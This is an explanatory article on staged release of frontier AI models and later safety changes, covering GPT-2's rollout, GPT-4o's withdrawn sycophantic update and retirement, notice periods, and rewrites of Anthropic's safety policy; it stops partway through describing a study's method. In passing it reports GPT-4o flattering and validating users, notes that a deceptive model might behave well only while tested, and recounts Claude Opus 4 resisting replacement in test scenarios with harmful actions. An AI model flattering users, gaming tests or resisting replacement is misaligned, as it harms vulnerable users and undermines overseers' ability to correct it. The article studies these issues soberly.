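# Staged release of frontier AI models and agreements on later safety changes

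## What staged release is and what can be changed after it

Staged release is the practice of making an AI model available in steps, with a decision before each step. A developer may stage a release by size, publishing a small version before the full one; by user group, starting with a few vetted organisations (known as trusted access); or by capability, letting the model answer questions before letting it run code. The practice matters most for frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, because even their developers don't know everything these models can do at release. Many releases therefore come with a promise to add or improve some safeguard later. The value of that promise depends on what a developer or regulator can still change once people are using the model.

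### The parts of a deployed model

A chatbot has several parts, and some are far easier to change than others. The weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds. The developer adds system instructions, which the model receives before every conversation, and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Monitoring consists of the logs of use and the people and programs that search them for abuse. Access rules set who may use the model, how much and for what.

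The weights take the longest to change. Training a new base model takes months. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, often takes days or weeks, including testing, and needs the cooperation of whoever holds the weights. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an incident-response plan for AI companies, lists fine-tuning among the ways to remove a dangerous ability from a model already in use, but adds that one common form, training on people's ratings of answers, only steers the model away from dangerous answers. The ability stays in the weights, where a jailbreak (a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block) may reach it. Restoring the previous version is faster, but it helps only if that version does not have the same fault.

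A developer can rewrite the system instructions in minutes, and the change applies to every conversation started afterwards. Businesses that build products on a model add their own instructions, so customers control part of this layer. This layer is weak, though, because a model may not follow written instructions.

Classifiers fall somewhere in between. Their developer can make an existing one stricter almost at once, but it will then block more harmless requests. Teaching it to recognise a new kind of attack takes longer, because that requires collecting examples and retraining it, and the attackers may be quicker. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a company's filters prevent misuse for six months. Then a rival model's weights leak, and people use that model to write better attacks. The company cannot fix the weaknesses fast enough, so it withdraws its own model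 entirely until it has trained new defences against the leaked one.

Monitoring does not itself change the model, but developers use it to learn when something needs changing. It is slow to build because it requires staff who know what normal use looks like. *Deployment corrections* proposes giving this job to a security operations centre, a team typically on duty around the clock, with one clear owner for the process.

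Access rules are the quickest to change and offer the widest range of options. A developer can block an account, cap the number of prompts per hour, switch off fine-tuning or web browsing, forbid a whole class of uses, or take the model off the market. Most of these changes take only as long as the decision to make them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic triggers where a failure spreads fast, or where the developer has promised in advance to act at a given threshold. They keep manual triggers for unforeseen problems that no threshold covers.

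A regulator normally orders the developer to change these parts rather than changing them itself. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, the European Commission can request information, demand access to a model or have it recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The legal procedure therefore adds to the time the engineering takes.

A change to a released model can be quick to make and still disrupt the people who use it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its language model Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been out long enough for anyone to depend on it. They worry that companies will hesitate to act once a model runs inside many other products, because a shutdown would break customers' applications and, in some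 industries, could lead to deaths. Much of their advice is about limiting this disruption. They recommend that developers write the right to restrict a model into their contracts, agree on fallback systems with customers in safety-critical work, and use narrow restrictions instead of a full shutdown when those are enough.

### Hosted models and public weights

All of this assumes a hosted model, one that runs on computers the developer controls. Users send it requests and receive answers, but they never hold the weights. Any change the developer makes applies to all users at once, whether or not they want it. A hosted model can also leave service and return with different safeguards, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did in 2026.

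A developer loses nearly all of this control when it releases open weights, which anyone can download. The download does not include system instructions, classifiers or monitoring, so whoever runs the model decides whether to add them. Refusals trained into the weights remain, but anyone with the skill to fine-tune the model can try to remove them. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make people install it. O'Brien and colleagues leave open-weight models out of their plan for this reason, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for them. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a set of voluntary guidelines from the University of California, Berkeley, likewise concludes that a developer that releases its weights cannot decommission the systems other people build with them.

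In 2022 Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion in steps, with a hosted version first and the weights to follow. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. The company had planned to publish them anyway, so the main effect of the leak was to make them available early. A developer that meant to keep its weights private would lose control of the model if they leaked. Any plan to fix problems in a hosted model after release therefore depends on the security of the developer and of any partner company that holds a copy.

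### Promises to change something later

Authorisation is the decision to allow a release, whether the developer alone or a public authority makes it. A revision window is a period after authorisation in which stated parts of a model or its safeguards may or must change. "Revision window" is not an established legal term, but arrangements that fit it exist. For example, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them was to start a year later. artificialintelligenceact.eu describes the year between as a grace period in which providers could work with the EU's AI Office to reach the required standard.

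A pre-commitment is a promise, made before or at release, to make a given change later or if a stated event occurs. For example, a company might tell its customers at launch that it will halve the hourly limit on prompts if it detects an organised attack. Deferred safety work is testing, or a safeguard, that the developer knows is incomplete at authorisation and promises to complete later. For example, a developer might start selling a model after safety tests in English only and promise tests in other languages later. Lock-in is when a choice has become too difficult or impossible to reverse. Published weights are locked in as soon as an outsider downloads them, while a hosted model becomes locked in gradually as users such as hospitals or power companies come to rely on it.

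How strongly a promise binds a developer depends on its form. If the developer commits to a specific change by a set date ("we will add this classifier by 1 March"), anyone can check that day whether it has been made. A promise to make a change if some event happens is harder to enforce. Somebody has to define the event and watch for it, and the response has to be clear beforehand. Otherwise, the developer can decide that the event has not quite happened. A promise only to review the matter is the weakest, because the developer can keep it in full without changing anything.

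Promises can also work against safety, because a developer bound to a launch date has less room to act on a bad test result. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, advise developers against firmly promising customers or investors that a model will be out by a certain date.

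### GPT-2, February to November 2019

The term "staged release" became familiar in AI through GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that OpenAI would withhold the full model and publish only a much smaller version, because it feared people would use the full one to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. The post gave no timetable for further releases, and OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

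OpenAI moved from withholding the model to a "staged release" in May, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). An update that month described this as the gradual release of a family of models, with time after each stage to study the effects. OpenAI eventually released four sizes. The scores in the table are from a survey by OpenAI's partners at Cornell University, in which people rated the credibility of the generated text on a scale up to 10.

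| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI said the factors it weighed in its May decision included how easily different users could get coherent text out of each model size, how soon others were likely to build and publish something similar, what use and misuse had come to light, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. It also gave the two largest versions to partners in AI and security research so they could study them before the public had access.

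By August, one experiment had found that 72% of a group of readers judged articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI estimated that a working detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. In its research, existing methods reached accuracies in the low to mid 90s, and did worse once someone had fine-tuned the model. OpenAI still released the 774-million-parameter version. It planned to publish the full model "in a few months", but said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version just released, could change the plan. This was close to a promise triggered by an event, but a loose one, because OpenAI did not say how much misuse would count or what it would do if it found any.

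OpenAI released the full model in November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and so shown that extremist groups could misuse it. A new detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI said was too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI thought the credibility scores favoured release because the full model scored only slightly higher than the version already released.

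Each of these findings is weaker evidence that the release was safe than it seems. The rise from 6.72 to 6.91 was small, and much smaller than the previous stage's rise from 6.07 to 6.72. But OpenAI was comparing the full model with its own August release, which it could no longer take back. Comparing each stage only with the one before makes every step look modest. The detector missed about one text in twenty, while the August standard allowed at most one error in a thousand, so OpenAI released the full model with the detection problem unsolved. OpenAI also had no logs to check for misuse, because people ran GPT-2 on their own machines, and it conceded that it could not be aware of all threats.

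Each stage was irreversible because it consisted of publishing weights, so OpenAI kept control only over the versions it had not yet published. If the Middlebury researchers had found a propaganda campaign using the 774-million-parameter version in September, OpenAI could have withheld the full model but could not have done anything about the copies already in circulation. Withholding later versions was also becoming less useful. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI continued the staged release partly to give the field a complete example to study.

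Opinion at the time was split over whether the staged release had been worthwhile. In MIT Technology Review, Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and research body to which OpenAI belonged, called it a useful experiment. Vanya Cohen, who had built an open replica of GPT-2, argued that withholding the model delayed work on countermeasures more than it delayed copying, because a large language model was the best tool for detecting its own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release was of little use for a model so easy to replicate but might be valuable as a precedent.

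### What staging is for

The most obvious reason to stage a release is to gain time. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such models, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). Testing before release does not provide enough time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) found that no frontier company appeared to give outside evaluators more than 20 business days, the minimum in the EU's code of practice. Substantial research on a system's effects takes several weeks, often months and sometimes years, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, which also notes that staged releases have no standard length.

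Some of a model's abilities and risks become apparent only in use. Many months after GPT-3 appeared, researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it markedly better at some tasks. Shevlane and colleagues cite this as an example of a previously unknown ability. O'Brien and colleagues add problems that no laboratory test can fully reproduce, such as interactions with other systems, unforeseen misuse, and harms that build up slowly. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

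Shevlane and colleagues derive from this a rule for hosted models: the developer widens the model's exposure to the world as evidence of its safety accumulates, first from internal and external tests and then from small early deployments. They list settings the developer can adjust along the way, including the number of users, the permitted uses, how long a chain of actions the model may take on its own, which tools it can operate, whether users may fine-tune it, and how closely the developer monitors its output. Review continues throughout, and the developer may at any time find cause to narrow the deployment again or end it. This is the main difference from GPT-2's staged release, which could only move forward. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge a limit to their proposal, since a sufficiently capable and badly aligned model (one whose behaviour departs from what its makers intended) could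 pose extreme risks even in a small, restricted deployment.

The evidence from an early stage also depends on who takes part. Early users whom the developer picks may leave whole areas of use untried, and they may keep quiet about bad results for fear of losing access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose them instead.

There is a reasonable argument that staging the release of a hosted model adds little. If the new model is only slightly more capable than those people can already use, there is no large jump in capability to soften. A narrow first stage would reveal nothing new if the developer's tests drew out every dangerous ability, the developer left a margin in case the tests missed something, its safeguards withstood attack, and its monitoring caught the misuse that got through. Some stages are also hard to enforce.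 Much of a model's power comes from software that users build around it so that it can plan and act over many steps, and usage limits, monitoring and terms of service only partly prevent users from building it.

The argument is sound only if the new model is not well ahead of its predecessors and its testing and safeguards are excellent at every point. Either condition can fail, and four weeks of outside testing is little basis for assuming the second. Where testing and safeguards are weak, the same reasoning makes staging more important. It is also unwise to drop one layer of protection because the others look strong. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes the American bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. The accident disabled three of one bomb's four safety mechanisms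 at once, and a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. Similarly, an early stage with few users could limit the harm if the tests and filters share a blind spot.

Staging has since become standard advice. Barrett and colleagues list staged release or controlled access among their high-priority steps for reducing risk, and tell developers to plan gradual, phased releases while watching for misuse. They are strictest about open weights. A developer that wants to publish the weights of a model at or near the frontier should first offer it in hosted form, and should publish them only if no substantial harm has emerged "over a sufficient time period" and it is confident enough that it can manage the risks. Models beyond the existing frontier should get the longest and deepest evaluation. This puts the reversible stage before the irreversible one, which GPT-2's release did not do. An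 interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed a similar order, with research papers published first, then hosted access, and the weights last.

Barrett and colleagues give no figure for how long a sufficient period is, and they let the developer that wants to publish judge whether it is confident enough. In their own example, Elon Musk's company xAI followed the recommended order by offering its model Grok-1 in hosted form before releasing the weights, but Barrett and colleagues did not know what safety testing the company had done before it released them.

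## GPT-4o: a withdrawn update and a model users refused to give up

GPT-4o was the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT from May 2024 to August 2025. OpenAI hosted the model, so the company could change or remove it at any time. In April 2025 it withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o within days. In August it removed the model, but users protested so strongly that OpenAI promised the next day to bring it back. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months.

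### The April 2025 update

OpenAI regularly retrained GPT-4o to adjust its personality and make it more helpful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the method. Engineers first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals might reflect whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The outcome depends on how much weight each signal gets.

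For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. In an invented example, someone asks about a bad business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while user ratings give the honest answer 4 and the flattering one 9. If user ratings count for a tenth of the total, the honest answer scores 7.6 and the flattering one 5.4. If they count for half, the honest answer scores 6 and the flattering one 7.

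The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted it to have.

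None of OpenAI's release tests specifically measured sycophancy. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. A small group of users tried the update in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

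OpenAI employees described a more specific warning to the New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former staff for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and had opened a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. According to OpenAI, however, hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Four employees also said that people in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to the version OpenAI chose. The test was in effect a first stage of release, but it measured how much people liked the model, so flattery improved the score.

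The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. After seeing complaints and internal data, OpenAI rewrote the model's system instructions late on Sunday night to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The rollback was quick because OpenAI had an earlier version ready, but that version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, in which nine people went to hospital and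 three died. These cases suggest that undoing the April update left a serious problem in place, though they don't establish how much harm any one version caused.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes hold an extra "alpha" stage for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It set no dates for these changes. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI announced its updates, but not how seriously it took testers' doubts. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) complains that OpenAI was still making frequent undocumented changes to GPT-5 that August, but gives no examples.

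### The removal and return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI gave no notice period. Old conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Companies that used GPT-4o through the API, the interface for building it into other software, kept their access.

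OpenAI said it wanted to simplify the choice of models for ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, but the change also had a safety benefit. The week before, the company had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. GPT-5 was less likely to validate whatever users said. The non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models in October and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

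Many users wanted GPT-4o back. One Reddit post accusing OpenAI of a bait-and-switch drew 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. The post's writer said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. On 8 August Altman announced that the model would return for ChatGPT Plus subscribers, and on 12 August he said all paying users had it back. He promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that not keeping the model available for a time was "a miss" (TechBriefly, 2025).

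After bringing GPT-4o back, OpenAI tried to make it safer by changing the system around it. In September it began testing a router that sent individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to GPT-5 or to a model that reasons for longer. People who had chosen GPT-4o objected that they were no longer always talking to it. Turley explained the router after what he called "strong reactions" from users, in a statement Willison reproduced.

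The dispute also affected later models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, Turley told staff that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI later said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

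On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. It said these improvements were now in place and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI gave no count, but 0.1% of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025 would be 800,000. The daily number would be lower, because fewer people use ChatGPT on any one day. The percentage understates demand, because only paying customers could select the model after August 2025. Business and education customers could keep using it in their custom chatbots until 3 April.

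This time OpenAI did not reverse the retirement, even though the protest was larger. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the retirement in February. The six months in which both models were available may have made the decision easier, since most users had moved to newer models by then and the retirement affected fewer people.

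### What tied users to GPT-4o

The protest shows how a hosted model can become hard to withdraw even while its developer has full technical control. Users were tied to GPT-4o by emotional attachment, working habits, and products that relied on its particular behaviour.

Attachment to the model was the most visible reaction. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed a personal bond with GPT-4o, and about 13% said the user depended on it for work or other practical tasks. Some users had named their chatbot and did not believe it could exist on another model. Naito examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones.

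Some users had spent months learning which prompts worked with GPT-4o and what it tended to get wrong. Their habits were hard to transfer, and a new model could make this knowledge useless even if it scored higher on every test. One creative professional described the loss of GPT-4o as losing a business partner without notice. In Wu's sample, users said there was no equivalent alternative in 28% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model.

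Businesses that built products on GPT-4o faced a similar technical problem, because changes in the model's answers could break software tuned to the old ones. OpenAI gave these customers more time, and its API keeps dated copies of some models to prevent unexpected changes in behaviour. Even so, Wu notes that OpenAI removed the API version closest to the later ChatGPT model on 17 February 2026. The newest dated copy still available was from November 2024.

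These studies give little evidence of how common such ties were. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and Wu's came from a self-selected group who averaged almost ten posts each. Wu also used an AI model to sort the posts and has so far published only preliminary checks of its accuracy. OpenAI's analysis of a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users. That would be 1.2 million of 800 million users, but the figure covers attachment to ChatGPT in general.

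Researchers also disagree about what the attachment means. Wu and Lai treat it as part of the model's value to users, which a developer should consider before withdrawing it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence its users to oppose its removal, which would make the attachment itself a safety concern. Both views can be right, since a model may comfort someone and also make them dependent. But if the warning is sound, a developer can't treat strong protest as evidence that a model is safe to keep.

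The April rollback was easier because the new version had been available for only a few days and almost nobody had come to depend on it. Users remembered the previous version, and the most vocal of them wanted it back, so user complaints and safety concerns were both reasons to withdraw the update. In August the two conflicted. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, and users complained about the safer model. A revision window for a hosted model can therefore become difficult to use long before it formally closes. Naito goes further and argues that attachment shortens the period in which companies and regulators can effectively control a model's behaviour. Posts from two days are not enough to establish that, and OpenAI did eventually retire GPT-4o, but the delay left a model with known weaknesses in use for six more months.

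### Notice periods and stored weights

OpenAI has since given notice before removing models from ChatGPT, though the amount of notice has varied. The last row of the table comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the company's announcements.

| Model | Announced | Removed from ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | none |
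| GPT-4o, retirement | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23 November 2026 | 23 December 2026 (planned) | 30 days |

Advance notice probably reduces some kinds of resistance more than others. Lai found demands about users' rights in 52% of posts that described the change as forced, compared with 15% of posts with little or no language about lost choice. The first group contained only 31 posts, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Expressions of grief and betrayal showed no such pattern, which suggests that notice would do less for people who feel they are losing a companion. Anthropic gave two months' notice before shutting off three of its Claude 3 models in 2025, and about 200 people still came to a mock funeral in San Francisco.

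A notice period also keeps the old model in use, which is a problem if it is being removed for safety reasons. Platformer recommended at least several months' notice, except where there was a risk of catastrophic harm. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's policy for API customers, has a broader exception. If safety or compliance concerns require an earlier retirement, the company will give as much notice as is reasonably possible. Such an exception is most useful if customers know about it before they depend on the model. Altman's promise of "plenty of notice" for GPT-4o did not include such an exception.

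In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic made a different kind of promise, to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Storing weights is cheap, but the cost of keeping models available to the public rises roughly in line with their number. Keeping the weights makes retirement reversible, and researchers may be able to go back to an old model to study a fault they missed. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users and, on request, through the API. It has not committed to doing this for other models.

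One of Anthropic's reasons is its hope that a gentler retirement process will make models less likely to resist being replaced. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, and it took harmful actions when it had no other way to avoid this. Storing weights would make models safer to replace if it reduced such behaviour, but Anthropic has not shown that it does.

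Storing a model's weights helps with safety changes as long as the developer decides when to use them. The developer can withdraw the model without destroying it, which may make an early withdrawal easier to justify. Stored weights also give users a reason to keep campaigning, because the company can always bring the model back. In Wu's sample, about 3.5% of the posts with a specific demand called for long-term preservation or independent use of GPT-4o, including the release of its weights. Releasing them would have let people keep the model permanently, and OpenAI could no longer have routed their sensitive messages to a safer one.

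## Company safety frameworks: promises of later safeguards and how they were rewritten

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and it promised one only after the update had gone wrong. For the most dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, developers have tried to make their promises earlier, in safety frameworks. A safety framework is a published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards before training or release can continue. Twelve developers have published one, including Anthropic (the Responsible Scaling Policy), OpenAI (the Preparedness Framework) and Google DeepMind (the Frontier Safety Framework).

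### How a framework works as a promise

In a safety framework, a developer commits in advance to stronger safeguards for any model that reaches a specified level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. It tests each new model, perhaps by asking one group of novices to plan the work with the model and another to plan it with only a search engine. If the first group does much better, the model has crossed the threshold, and the developer must not release it until the matching safeguards are ready. These might include classifiers that block questions about dangerous pathogens and better security against theft of the model's weights.

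This arrangement lets a developer put off finishing safeguards against an ability that no model has yet, provided they are ready by the time one does. The developer also sets the standard before knowing which product it will delay or how much the delay will cost.

The weakness of this promise is that the developer writes the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. If novices do somewhat better with the model, the developer decides whether the improvement is "substantial". The developer can also rewrite the framework, and Anthropic's has the longest public record of revisions.

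### Anthropic's promise to define the next level

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that the company defined a series of capability levels and the safeguards each would need, which it called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

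At that point Anthropic had defined ASL-2, which covered its existing models, and ASL-3, the next level. It promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" and to continue in the same way up the scale. The framework therefore deferred some safety work to a deadline that depended on how fast Anthropic's own models improved.

The deadline came in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's testers found that the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons, and the company released it with ASL-3 protections. These included classifiers for weapons-related content, payments to people who report jailbreaks, and stronger security for the model weights. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these protections, but it called the step "precautionary and provisional" because it could not clearly rule out the danger. The framework worked as intended in this respect, because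 the safeguards were ready on launch day and the company chose caution when a test result was unclear.

Anthropic did worse on its promise about ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), a newsletter article published the day Opus 4 was released, pointed out that Anthropic's policy, as updated on 14 May, did not define ASL-4. Anthropic still said it had ruled out the need for the ASL-4 standard for Opus 4.

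A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. In October 2024 Anthropic had redefined the levels as increasingly strict sets of safety measures, and it no longer had to define future levels in advance. After the article came out, Anthropic added that its policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. This was true, but Anthropic had originally promised to define both the thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", tests that show a model is getting close to them, before it trained an ASL-3 model. The 2025 policy had only high-level thresholds.

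The two sides also disagreed about how openly Anthropic had made the change. Obsolete first reported that the version history on the company's website did not flag the change, then added a correction saying that a redline (a marked-up copy showing the edits) was available from the same page and discussed it. One reader noted in a comment that Anthropic had replaced the old promise with a promise to revisit its thresholds once a model reached a new level.

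On this evidence, Anthropic followed the policy in force in May 2025 but did not do what it had promised in 2023. Whether it broke a promise depends on whether a company may replace a commitment before it falls due. If it may, Anthropic has promised only to follow whatever its policy says at the time. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. This procedure makes hasty changes less likely, but it gives regulators and customers no power to block them.

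### The withdrawal of the commitment to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework took effect on 24 February 2026. It removed the original's central promise to pause scaling models or delay their deployment whenever a model's abilities outpaced the company's safety measures. Firstpost reported that Anthropic had told Business Insider it would no longer abide by this commitment.

Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation as reasons for the revision, and said the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that the company had hoped for. The journalist Julia Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes its main argument that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe.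 Anthropic (2026) also presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

In place of the pause, Anthropic undertook to explain itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has sections on Risk Reports, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and recommendations for the whole industry. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), describes how they work:

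- Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report with the threats it has considered, its evidence, its safeguards and its estimate of the overall risk. It will "work towards a practice of" seeking thorough public review of these reports by outsiders.
- The roadmap lists planned safety work. Anthropic may change the plans, though it says it will try not to make them less ambitious.
- The chief executive, the chief science officer, the board and the Trust each have a chance to block a large advance in capability.
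- ASL-3 protections continue to apply to Anthropic's models.
- The industry recommendations describe what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should have to do. Anthropic does not commit to meeting them alone, and a separate appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors.

Mowshowitz calls version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The 2023 policy required Anthropic to stop if a model reached a new level of danger before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 instead requires the company to describe the risk, and its leaders then decide whether the benefits outweigh it.

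Anthropic's argument about competitors has some merit. A pause by one company does little good if a less careful rival releases a similar model a month later. But this problem was foreseeable. Obsolete reports that a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company said in February 2024 that voluntary policies work only for a time, and that competitive pressure overrides them as AI gets close to human level. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing is hard, and Anthropic withdrew its promise when pausing had become harder.

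Mowshowitz gives Anthropic some credit for withdrawing commitments openly, arguing that this shows more integrity than silently breaking them later or changing them just before a release. But he also says Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

The dispute continued in October 2026, when the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the revision among Anthropic's failings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the reply from Dario Amodei, the chief executive, who defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also pointed out that Anthropic had its first models of the powerful Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when stronger cybersecurity safeguards were in place. By his account, the company probably lost a good part of a lead of several months as a result. Anthropic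 therefore still delayed a release for safety reasons after it had stopped promising to. But nobody outside the company could have counted on the delay in advance, and a pre-commitment is meant to provide that assurance.

### Changes the companies did not announce

Anthropic was open about dropping the pause, but the same revision contained dozens of smaller changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how many such changes developers disclosed in their own accounts of each revision, such as changelogs and blog posts. Zhu collected these accounts and every retrievable public version of the twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published at least two versions. From these, Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them.

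A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a result. Replacing "must" with "may" is material, for example, and correcting a typing error is not. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. There were three possible answers where an account existed:

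- *Announced*: the reader would learn of the change and its direction.
- *Partially announced*: the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but gives neither the direction nor the substance of the change.
- *Silent*: the account does not mention even the group.

The study has two measures of silence, which differ in how they treat partial announcements:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

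lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

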